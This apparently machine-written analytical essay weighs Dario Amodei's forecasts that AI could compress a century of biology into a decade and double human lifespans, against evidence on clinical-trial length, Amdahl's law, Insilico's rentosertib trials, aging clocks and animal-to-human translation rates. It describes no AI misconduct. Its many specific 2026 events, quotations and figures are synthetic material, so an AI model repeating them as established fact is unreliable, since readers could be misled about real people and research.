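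He responds that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Researchers need thousands of patients to detect a small benefit but far fewer to detect a large one. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months. He thinks a very effective drug could get through in about a year, though critics dispute this. He also hopes that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, will reduce the number of human trials. Since researchers can't wait decades for each result on aging, he wants a biomarker that a drug could improve only by slowing aging.

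Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to be done after others. But he is open to the possibility of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

### What Amodei and Hassabis have said since

PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that Amodei, speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 23, 2025, called doubling the lifespan in five to ten years "not at all crazy". He reasoned that this would follow if AI can do a century of biology in that time and if people would otherwise have doubled the lifespan in a century. Albert Bourla, the chief executive of Pfizer, agreed on the same panel that AI was cutting drug discovery from years to months. But he said that after finding a target on a cancer cell, a company must still match it with an antibody and arm the antibody with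 a "warhead" that kills cancer cells and spares healthy ones.

Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. That April he told the CBS program 60 Minutes that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", and he thought this might be within reach in about a decade. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* plays the clip beside similar remarks by Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In June Hassabis also expected AI to lengthen lives but did not say by how much. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported that he expected people to begin spreading through the galaxy in 2030.

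Amodei repeated the claim about doubled lifespans on 60 Minutes in November 2025, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). His statements in 2026 have mostly been about disease. In January he wrote about the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer". That would put its arrival in 2027 or 2028 and the results 5 to 10 years later, between 2032 and 2038. This is only slightly later than the 2031 to 2036 that his 2024 essay suggested on an aggressive timeline.

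In August, Amodei conceded that AI companies had not yet kept their promises. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes him calling the talk of curing cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring". Later that month he again forecast cures for most diseases in five to ten years, according to The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). He repeated the forecast in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which also called for slower progress in AI so that work on its risks could keep up. If companies took his advice, powerful AI and the cures that depend on it would come later.

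He made his boldest claim about disease in November, in a video for investors in Anthropic's stock offering. He predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (transcribed in Reece's *Disease relics*, 2026). As EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out, his 2024 forecast depended on powerful AI arriving first and set a different goal for each disease. Amodei had expected only better treatment for heart disease and had warned that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

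*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called the timeline impossible. *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (Shrivastav) reports that drug-company executives were also skeptical, arguing that AI cannot bypass trials and regulatory approval.

### Powerful AI and the speed of checking

The arrival of powerful AI was the most speculative part of the argument in 2024 and now looks like one of the safest. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems. On November 20, 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's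 *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". An AI that can help to settle this problem could plausibly have good ideas about biology, though the proof is not evidence that AI can run such a project alone.

However, mathematicians can check a proof much faster than doctors can check a treatment. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No computer can verify in the same way that a drug slows aging. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, explains for regulators that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is not evidence that a drug will help patients.

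Slow checking also makes it harder for an AI to become good at a task. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that language and image models improved quickly partly because people could judge the output at a glance. Nobody can judge a treatment's effects over decades that quickly. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* adds that an AI needs rich human data, especially from small early studies, to design good drugs. Trials therefore provide knowledge for designing drugs as well as a final test of them, and a shortage of trials would hold back even a very capable AI.

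Amodei's hope for better laboratory models faces the same difficulty. Researchers can trust a simulated patient only after comparing its predictions with what happened to real patients. They have decades of records for many cancers but none for drugs that slow human aging, because nobody has yet found such a drug.

### Whether a few discoveries drive biology

Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late is CRISPR. He describes it as a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s and took another 25 years to put to use. But the Japanese team that noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 did not know what they did. In 2005 several groups found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and in 2007 scientists at the food company Danisco showed that bacteria use them as a defense. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and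 their colleagues turned the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA in 2012, only five years later.

Much of the delay therefore came from experiments that had to be done in sequence. An AI might still have shortened it, because researchers found the match with viruses by searching databases, which a computer can do continuously. The case supports a faster pace of discovery but is weak evidence for a tenfold increase.

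His observation that the same people keep making big discoveries also has more than one possible explanation. They may be more skillful, but scientists who succeed once also get more money, better students and more of the credit for shared work. If those advantages explain the pattern, adding a million clever researchers without adding laboratories would help less than he expects.

AI has begun to make discoveries of this general kind. In September, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported that Claude had found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. If it does, it is the sort of tool Amodei had in mind. But he counts about one major discovery a year, so a tenfold rise would mean about ten a year. It also often takes years to learn which discoveries were major. Germ theory and CRISPR, for example, both looked like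 curiosities to many people at first.

A discovery also takes time to become a medicine. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023, 11 years after the 2012 paper. At that pace, if powerful AI arrived in 2027 and invented ten tools as good as CRISPR in its first year, treatments based on them would reach patients around 2038. For Amodei's forecast to come true, this interval would also have to shrink.

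### Whether progress can run ten times as fast

Suppose that major discoveries account for half of biological progress and that AI makes them ten times as often, while the other half continues at its current pace. If the two halves add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and a century of progress takes about 18 years, instead of the 10 it would take if all the work sped up tenfold. But the slower work may have to come after each discovery, as testing does. If that work takes up half the total time and does not speed up, biology moves only 1.8 times as fast, and a century of progress takes 55 years. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer engineering, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go.

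Amodei can reply that AI would speed up the slower work too, since he expects it to perform or direct nearly everything biologists do. That is a good reply for laboratory work, much of which robots could do around the clock, but it is less convincing for aging, where the slow step is waiting to see how treatments affect people.

His baseline may also be too high. A paper from OpenAI reports that biomedical discovery is slowing and that the cost of developing drugs doubles about every nine years. At that rate, costs grow tenfold in 30 years, so an AI that made drug development ten times cheaper would only bring costs back to their level in the mid-1990s. If progress would have slowed further without AI, the next century's progress, which AI is supposed to compress, would be smaller than the last century's.

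### Whether 150 is "on trend"

Even if AI did deliver a century of progress in ten years, it would not follow that life expectancy would reach 150. By Amodei's figures, life expectancy rose from 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, a gain of 35 years. The same gain again would bring it to 110. He reaches 150 by assuming that life expectancy grows by roughly the same factor each century, which would require a gain of 75 years, more than twice the last one.

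The evidence does not favor doubling, so the choice of factor matters. The record life expectancy tracked by Oeppen and Vaupel rose in a nearly straight line, by about 24 years per century however high the starting point. A century of such progress would cut death rates about eightfold, while doubling would require a 430-fold cut in the model population.

The usual objection is that the twentieth century's gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, which medicine cannot do twice. Amodei concedes that slowing aging would take different methods, but he argues that "smooth trends in anything complex" always combine very different components, so human science would probably find a way to continue this one. Oeppen and Vaupel's findings support him here, since life expectancy in their data kept rising after the gains shifted from the young to the old. But it rose at a rate of 24 years per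 century, which is too slow to double the human lifespan in a century.

The next table compares several kinds of success, starting from a life expectancy of 80.

| If this happened | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| 50 years of progress at the record pace | 92 |
| 100 years of progress at the record pace | 104 |
| A 95 percent cut in deaths from every cause | about 114 |
| The twentieth century's gain of 35 years again | 115 |
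| Aging at half speed from birth | about 144 |
| Aging at half speed from 50, among people who reach 50 | about 100 |

The third row is relevant to claims by both Amodei and Hassabis. Amodei thinks AI could cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more. If it also cut deaths from every other cause, including accidents, by 95 percent, people would still die at about 114 on average, because the remaining risk would keep doubling every eight years. Curing "all disease" would extend lives beyond that only if "disease" included aging itself.

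The cancer trend Amodei cites also falls short of his forecast. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87 percent in a century, and a 95 percent cut would take almost 150 years. This gap is small compared with the one for lifespan, which is one reason to take his forecasts for particular diseases more seriously than his forecast of a 150-year lifespan.

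### Rats, turtles and whales

Amodei also makes an argument that does not depend on any trend. He writes that drugs can already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent and that some turtles live for 200 years, and he concludes that humans are clearly not at a theoretical limit.

The gains in rodents are real, but the same percentage gain in people would raise a life expectancy of 80 only to between 100 and 120, which is short of double. The studies of underfed monkeys and de Grey's argument about long-lived species both give reason to doubt that people would gain the same percentage.

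Long-lived species are a better argument, though Amodei could have picked a stronger example than turtles, whose cold blood lets them live slowly. Bowhead whales are warm-blooded and seem to live for more than 200 years, which is good evidence that a mammal's body can last that long. But a whale has its genes from conception, and they took millions of years to evolve. A doctor treating a 60-year-old has to change a body that has already grown and partly worn out, and the last two rows of the table show that it matters a great deal when a treatment begins. The whales are therefore a reason to think that living to 150 is possible, but a much weaker reason to expect it for people now in middle age.

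Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that people might double the human lifespan within the predicted 5 to 10 years without knowing it. Someone who was 50 when a treatment arrived in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2135. Until then, the evidence would have to come from death rates or biomarkers that researchers trusted.

### Zhavoronkov's dissent

Alex Zhavoronkov, who has spent his career trying to extend human life, is the founder and co-chief executive of Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI. In a September 2026 interview with the Wall Street Journal, he called the idea that AI has brought a doubled lifespan tantalizingly close "absolute nonsense". He said that in 150 years of drug discovery, nobody has clinically proved that any drug extends life, and that "you cannot buy one year of life with a drug" (Negrin Ochoa, 2026, *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*).

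Taken literally, this is too strong. Drugs for HIV have added decades to the lives of people with the virus, and statins prevent deaths from heart disease. But he is right about healthy people. No drug has passed such a test in them, and they would have to benefit for everyone to live to 150.

Zhavoronkov objects to the timescale rather than to AI in general. Hetzner (2024) reported him arguing that people who had perfected their diet, exercise and sleep "still aged, got diseases, and died", and that only a breakthrough with AI could extend life radically. He told the Journal that, in the most optimistic case, medicine might learn within about a decade to turn back a person's biological clock. His own company had just reported that patients taking rentosertib, its drug for a lung disease, looked younger on six aging clocks, by up to six years on one. He called the result very promising but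 said it would take a decade to prove that the drug was anti-aging, if regulators approved it at all.

If he is right, Amodei's schedule leaves time for one full test of an aging drug. Amodei himself assumes "a few tries", and the first try often fails, as Unity's did.

Zhavoronkov's co-chief executive, Feng Ren, sounded more hopeful about the same data. At a conference in Macau the day after the interview appeared, he said that "we might have a chance to stop biological aging" (Vincent, 2026, *Insilico's co-CEO hopes 'we might have a chance to stop biological aging'*). Insilico's shares had risen 11 percent since it announced the clock results. As the company's founder, Zhavoronkov stood to gain from excitement about aging, so his disagreement with Amodei carries extra weight.

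Others in the field worry that such promises could damage its reputation. Eric Verdin runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging in California. In a 2025 discussion of a prize for making patients' muscles, brains and immune systems twenty years younger by 2030, he cited a recent paper, apparently Olshansky's, which concluded that people are already close to a biological ceiling. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I do worry for the credibility of our field!"

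## Rentosertib, and why testing takes years

Zhavoronkov expects to need a decade to prove that a drug slows aging. Rentosertib, the lead drug at his company, Insilico, illustrates why testing takes so long. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs for no known reason. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to choose the protein that rentosertib blocks and to design the drug itself. The company says its phase 3 trial is the first for a drug that came from generative AI.

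### How Insilico found the drug

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the search for a drug target. A program called PandaOmics analyzed biological data from patients' lung tissue, along with scientific papers, grant applications and clinical trial records, and ranked genes by how promising they looked as targets. To test the method, the team trained it on data published before a certain date and checked whether it picked targets that drug companies took up later.

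The team limited the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off. It considered only those that a small molecule could reach and that few people had studied in this disease. TNIK ranked first. It takes part in several signaling pathways that drive scarring, but nobody had tried blocking it to treat lung fibrosis.

A second program, Chemistry42, started from TNIK's known three-dimensional structure and proposed molecules to fit the pocket where the enzyme binds its fuel, ATP. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early molecules bound tightly to TNIK, but liver enzymes broke them down too quickly and they barely dissolved in water, so the team did more rounds of design.

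According to Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022), the company had a drug candidate just under 18 months after it started, for about $2.6 million. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for this stage at 2.5 to 4 years. The work was faster than usual, but people still made important choices, such as which family of proteins to search, and chemists elsewhere had already made other TNIK inhibitors.

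### Eleven years from start to approval

Zhavoronkov told reporters at a July 2026 briefing that AI speeds up the work until a company has a drug candidate, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The table shows how long each stage of the program has taken or should take. The phase 2a dates come from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, and the planned dates from Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Insilico gave the first phase 3 patient the drug or a placebo on September 9, 2026.

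| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | Mid-2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Animal tests, then a tiny dose in eight volunteers | February 2021 to February 2022 | 12 |
| Phase 1 in healthy volunteers | February 2022 to April 2023 | 14 |
| Phase 2a in 71 patients | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 |
| Analysis and preparation for phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
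| Phase 3 in 320 patients (planned) | September 2026 to December 2029 | 39 |
| Application and approval (planned) | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 |

The whole program would take about 11 years. The part that AI transformed took Insilico 1.5 years instead of the usual 2.5 to 4, so AI shortened the path to patients by 1 to 2.5 years.

Insilico is moving quickly. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company skipped phase 2b, the larger mid-stage trial that usually comes before phase 3. The patients in phase 3 will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, but Insilico expects to need 26 months just to enroll them. With about 50 hospitals taking part, that works out to one new patient per hospital every four months. More money and better organization could shorten the recruitment, but not the 52 weeks of treatment.

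### What the phase 2a trial found

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, randomly assigned the 71 patients to one of three doses of rentosertib or to a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. Patients could keep taking their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

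The trial's main purpose was to test safety. In the rentosertib groups, 72 to 83 percent of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on the placebo. Each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so the largest gap was three people. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, one of the two approved drugs for the disease, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*.

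The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It normally falls as the disease progresses, and the approved drugs only slow the fall. Capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 in the placebo group.

The 95 percent confidence interval was 11 to 186 milliliters for the 60-milligram group and −116 to 76 milliliters for the placebo group. These intervals imply a difference of about 119 milliliters between the groups, with a margin of error of roughly 130 either way, so chance could explain it. The trial gave Insilico good reason to run a larger one, but it did not show that rentosertib works.

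### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind the table is Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that AI cannot speed up limits the whole. If a share p of a job goes s times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A drug program might take 12 years, with five years of laboratory work and seven years of trials and regulatory review. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, that stage would take half a year and the whole program 7.5 years, making it 1.6 times as fast. Even if the laboratory work were instantaneous, the program would still take seven years. For the whole program to run ten times faster, as Amodei's compressed century would require, trials and review would also have to run ten times faster, taking about eight months instead of seven years.

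The law limits how soon any one drug can arrive, but not how many drugs can be tested at once. If AI supplied ten times as many good candidates, and hospitals, volunteers and money for trials grew to match, patients would eventually get ten times as many new medicines.

### How far AI speeds up research

Estimates of s, the speed-up itself, vary widely. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications, most of them either below 3 or well above 10. They considered a factor of 2 realistic for current AI. For much more capable systems, they assumed 100 for mental work, such as designing experiments and writing papers, and 25 for physical laboratory work.

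They then applied a version of Amdahl's law that sets aside time nobody can compress, such as the time cells need to grow:

total time = compressible time / speed-up + non-compressible time

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of waiting for biological processes. The project takes 19.5 months with current AI and 3.6 months with the most capable AI, including the same three months of waiting.

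That tenfold gain is the best support in the literature for Amodei's figure, but it depends on a short wait. If the wait were six years instead of three months, as in a trial that follows people until many have died, the same AI would cut the project from 105 months to about 73.

Some of the high figures are also weak evidence. One came from a company that sells access to robotic laboratories, and another compared an AI that wrote an encyclopedia article in eight minutes with human editors who took 10 to 40 hours. When Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about the highest speed-ups, seven thought the figure for running experiments was too high, and seven said the same about generating hypotheses. They answered before AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so their doubts about hypotheses now deserve less weight than their doubts about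 experiments. One researcher pointed out that a study of what happens three months after a treatment takes at least three months.

Reported speed-ups in everyday professional work are closer to the low end. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite studies that found speed-ups of 1.3 in consulting and 1.7 in writing. An internal report by the software company GitHub found a speed-up of 2.2 for programmers using its AI assistant. For drug discovery up to the preclinical stage, industry reports estimated 1.3 to 2. These figures predate the AI systems of 2026, so the gains may now be larger. But Hebenstreit and colleagues also note that AI can shorten clinical trials only so far, because it can't speed up the biology.

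### The argument over one-year trials

In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials will speed up as AI designs better drugs, and suggested that they might take one year.

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster clinical trials, replied in an essay for Asimov Press that he had conflated a drug's chance of success with the length of its trial. Better drug design can raise the chance of success, but the length of the trial depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators and waiting for the drug to act, even if the drug is certain to work.

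Her example is osteoporosis, the thinning of bones that affects many women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, whose bones respond to drugs much as women's do. Phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for drugs in general. If the risk of failure were the main obstacle, many companies would be developing osteoporosis drugs, but only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

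Fractures are rare, even among people at high risk, so a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to show that a new drug prevents more of them than existing treatment does. Such a trial costs $500 million to $1 billion. Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer drugs, which found that regulators accepted quick surrogate endpoints in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but in only about half of those for solid tumors. Blood cancers also attracted 112 percent more private research money. She expects better AI to push investors further toward diseases with fast results and away from aging.

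The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence for Amodei's view, because they show that large trials don't have to take years. Pfizer and BioNTech began their phase 3 trial in late July 2020 and enrolled about 43,000 people. By mid-November, 170 of them had caught COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Regulators authorized the vaccine in December.

But the trial was fast for several reasons besides a very good vaccine. The disease was spreading so quickly that enough participants fell ill within weeks to test the vaccine. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked, companies overlapped the phases, and regulators reviewed the data as they came in. American regulators still wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, and a better vaccine would not have shortened that. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in about two days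 in January, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months.

Teslo is right that a higher chance of success does not by itself shorten a trial, but Amodei's better argument, from 2024, is about the size of a drug's effect. Doubling it cuts the number of patients a trial needs to about a quarter. If rentosertib were twice as effective as Insilico assumes, 80 patients might be enough, and at the planned pace the company could enroll them in six or seven months instead of 26. Phase 3 would then take about a year and a half instead of more than three years.

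But a smaller trial is less likely to reveal side effects. If half the patients take the drug, a serious reaction that affects one person in 100 has an 80 percent chance of appearing in a trial of 320 patients, but only a 33 percent chance in a trial of 80. Given the liver problems in phase 2a, regulators would have good reason to ask for more patients than they would need just to confirm the lung results.

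### Why aging is the hardest case

Lung fibrosis suits a quick trial because patients decline within months and regulators accept lung capacity as a measure of benefit. Aging has neither advantage. The obvious measure is death, but few people die in any one year, even at 70.

Suppose that researchers want to detect a treatment that cuts deaths by 20 percent. They split volunteers into two equal groups and accept the usual risks of error, a 5 percent chance of a false positive and a 20 percent chance of missing a real effect. The number of deaths they need to see is about

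31.4 / (ln h)²

where h is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the untreated group. For a 20 percent cut, h is 0.8 and the answer is about 630 deaths. In the model population used throughout, about 2 percent of people die each year at around age 70. The treated group would lose 1.6 percent a year, so the average is 1.8 percent, and collecting 630 deaths takes about 35,000 person-years. That means roughly 5,800 people for six years.

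Novo Nordisk's SELECT trial, reported in 2023, gave the obesity drug semaglutide or a placebo to 17,604 overweight people with heart disease and followed them for an average of 40 months. Of these, 833 died, and the death rate was 19 percent lower on the drug. Such trials are feasible when a company has a patented drug to sell, but this one took nearly five years from first enrollment to last visit.

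A 20 percent cut in deaths would also add only about two and a half years of life. The table shows how large a trial of a more ambitious treatment would have to be if 2 percent of the untreated group died each year.

| Effect of a treatment given at about 70 | Fewer deaths during the trial | People needed for six years | People needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying falls by 20 percent at once | 20 percent | 5,800 | 35,000 |
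| Aging runs at half speed from then on | 13 percent over six years, 2 percent over one | 14,500 | 3.3 million |
| The body becomes 20 years younger | 82 percent | 150 | 900 |

After a year on a drug that halved the speed of aging, people would be biologically only six months younger than untreated people of the same age. No practical one-year trial could detect that difference. A treatment that reversed aging by 20 years would show up in the death rate almost immediately, although a trial that small would see only about ten deaths. Amodei's one-year trial is therefore plausible for a treatment that reverses aging, but not for one that only slows it.

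The German writer Thomas Ramge gives a much longer estimate in an excerpt from his book *The End of Ageing* (2025). He argues that if a treatment lengthened life by 50 percent, doctors would need at least 50 years to prove it. Showing that the treatment works would take less time, because death rates would differ between treated and untreated patients long before the last patient died. But his estimate is about right for proving that people live to 120, since lower death rates at 75 do not guarantee lower death rates at 110.

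Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) is the trial that was supposed to persuade regulators to accept aging as a target for drugs. Nir Barzilai, of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, and his colleagues plan to give the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 who do not have diabetes. They would count each volunteer's first event, meaning a heart attack, a stroke, cancer, dementia, another major disease of old age, or death. If about 4 percent of the volunteers had an event each year, the trial would record 630 events in six years. A trial counting only deaths would need about twice as many people. If metformin delayed these diseases as a group, regulators would have a model for judging other drugs against aging.

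Barzilai's group discussed the design with American regulators in 2015 and estimated that the trial would cost roughly $50 million. Ten years later the group still did not have the money to start. Metformin is an old, cheap drug that any manufacturer can make, so no company would recover the cost of the trial. The sum is small for the field, where Altos Labs opened in 2022 with 60 times as much.

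The case for metformin has also weakened while TAME has waited for funding. Much of the drug's appeal came from a 2014 British study, which found that diabetics taking it outlived similar people without diabetes, but a 2022 Danish study did not find the same. TAME could easily fail even if somebody paid for it, and the next candidate would then need its own six-year trial.

### Six clocks and one lung drug

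If researchers had a reliable aging clock, they could avoid most of this waiting by measuring whether a drug made people biologically younger after a few months. Insilico published an early attempt at this in September 2026. Of the 71 patients in the phase 2a trial, 42 agreed to extra blood tests before treatment and after two, four and twelve weeks. The researchers measured 2,841 proteins in each sample and ran the results through six clocks built by different groups.

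The Next Web reports the main finding that, after four weeks, patients on 30 milligrams twice a day looked 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected on clocks built to estimate a person's age. The six years that Zhavoronkov mentioned to the Wall Street Journal was the largest reduction on any clock.

Chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. Zhavoronkov (2026), in *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, found statistically significant reductions in 21 of 54 comparisons between treated and untreated patients. When his team shuffled the data at random, an average of 0.15 comparisons showed such a reduction. It is harder to say what the clocks were measuring, and the journal's reviewers pressed him on it.

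Their central objection was that lung fibrosis affects the whole body. It causes inflammation and disturbs metabolism, and both make a person's blood look older. A drug that treated the disease would therefore make patients look younger on a clock even if it had no effect on aging. Zhavoronkov replied that patients whose lungs improved most were not much more likely to look younger, and that the drug had shifted proteins that also change during normal aging. One reviewer answered that lung capacity reflects only part of a patient's health, and called the second argument circular because clocks are built from proteins that change with age.

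Other details count against the anti-aging interpretation. The effect peaked at week four and had partly faded by week twelve, although patients were still taking the drug. The dose that helped the lungs most gave less consistent clock results than 30 milligrams twice a day. The analysis excluded patients who dropped out with severe side effects, and each treated group had only about 11 people. Zhavoronkov toned down the claims in the title, abstract and text, and presented the study as a model for adding clocks to ordinary trials of drugs for disease.

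Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told The Next Web that the agreement among six independent clocks convinced him more than the size of the effect. Levitt was on Insilico's scientific advisory board when rentosertib entered phase 1. He said the clocks share neither features nor training data, but a reviewer said they share many proteins and predict similar outcomes. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate tests would be.

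### Whether a clock can stand in for deaths

Aging clocks are good at predicting who will fall ill and die. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* (2025) describes clocks that researchers built from the blood proteins of 43,616 people in Britain and tested on people in China and the United States. People whose organs looked old for their age were more likely to develop diseases and die, even after the researchers adjusted for other risk factors.

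A surrogate endpoint has to meet a harder standard, because a treatment's effect on the measurement must predict how many lives the treatment will save. Heart specialists learned the difference around 1990. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers ran a randomized trial, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

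No aging clock has passed that kind of test, and researchers cannot run it directly because they have no drug known to slow human aging. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* argues that any clock might overestimate or underestimate a treatment's effect, and that nobody can tell in advance which. *Anticipatory Measure*, a history of Comfort's 1969 test battery, the ancestor of today's clocks, says such measures have long gone unvalidated partly because different organs age at different speeds.

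Researchers could partly test the clocks now by running them on stored blood from trials of drugs that reduced deaths, such as statins, blood pressure drugs and semaglutide. If the drugs that saved the most lives also lowered a clock's age estimate the most, regulators would have some reason to trust that clock. They would still not know whether it worked for a drug that acted on aging itself, in people who were not ill.

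Getting a new surrogate approved is slow even with good data. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as the main measure in osteoporosis trials. It took that long less because of the science than because many companies held the trial data separately, nobody had much reason to pay for a measurement that every competitor could then use, and the regulatory process was slow and opaque. AI could help to combine the data, but at that pace an aging clock that entered the process in 2027 would be accepted in 2039, a year after the end of Amodei's range for a doubled lifespan.

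### The first human test of reprogramming

Tests of treatments that reverse aging would depend less on clocks, because a large reversal would soon show in death rates. The most prominent attempt at reversal is partial cellular reprogramming. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that turn mature cells back into stem cells. Switching them on continuously in mice causes tumors, so researchers switch them on only briefly or leave out the gene most closely linked to cancer. They hope the cells will become younger while remaining skin, nerve or muscle cells.

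The best-known evidence that this lengthens normal lives comes from a 2023 experiment by an American company, Rejuvenate Bio. It gave three of the genes to mice that were already 124 weeks old. Their median remaining lifespan was about eighteen and a half weeks, compared with about nine for untreated mice. That is a 109 percent increase in remaining lifespan, but only about a 7 percent increase in total lifespan.

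ER-100, the therapy that a Californian doctor injected into a glaucoma patient's eye in April 2026, uses the same three genes. A harmless virus carries them into the retina, and they work only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can turn them off by stopping the pills. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and enclosed, a doctor can look directly at the treated nerve, and the patient's other eye offers a rough comparison.

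This first trial mainly tests safety. To treat aging throughout the body, researchers would have to deliver the genes to most of the cells in many organs, which no existing virus can do, and keep the risk of cancer low in all of them. If Insilico keeps to its schedule, rentosertib will have taken almost nine years to go from its first human dose to approval. At the same pace, ER-100 would become available as an eye treatment in early 2035.

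## How often promising results become treatments

Insilico's timetable for rentosertib depends on the drug working. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and most treatments that work in animals never reach a randomized trial in people. Researchers have counted these failures in several ways, and the counts give a base rate for any compound that lengthens the lives of mice.

### From the laboratory to a licensed treatment

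In 2003 Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced 101 findings that scientists had clearly presented as promising new ways to treat or prevent disease. The findings had appeared from 1979 to 1983 in six leading journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. By October 2002, 27 of them had led to a published randomized trial and 19 to a trial with a positive result. Regulators had licensed five, and doctors used only one of those widely.

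*Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, a critique of animal research, cites this study as evidence that basic research rarely produces treatments. *Animal to human translation*, a review of similar counts, reports that 16 of the interventions based on animal data reached clinical trials and 12 of those succeeded. A successful trial was therefore far from a guarantee of a license. Some findings may have needed more than 20 years to become treatments, so 5 percent is a minimum.

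Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, counted treatments instead of papers. They used 122 systematic reviews, published up to August 2023, that compared animal and human results for 367 treatments, including drugs, operations and diets, across 54 diseases. To judge success, the team checked for American approval and for recommendations in British and Swiss medical guidelines. Of the 281 treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50 percent had reached some kind of human study, 40 percent a randomized trial and 5 percent approval. Approval had taken a median of ten years.

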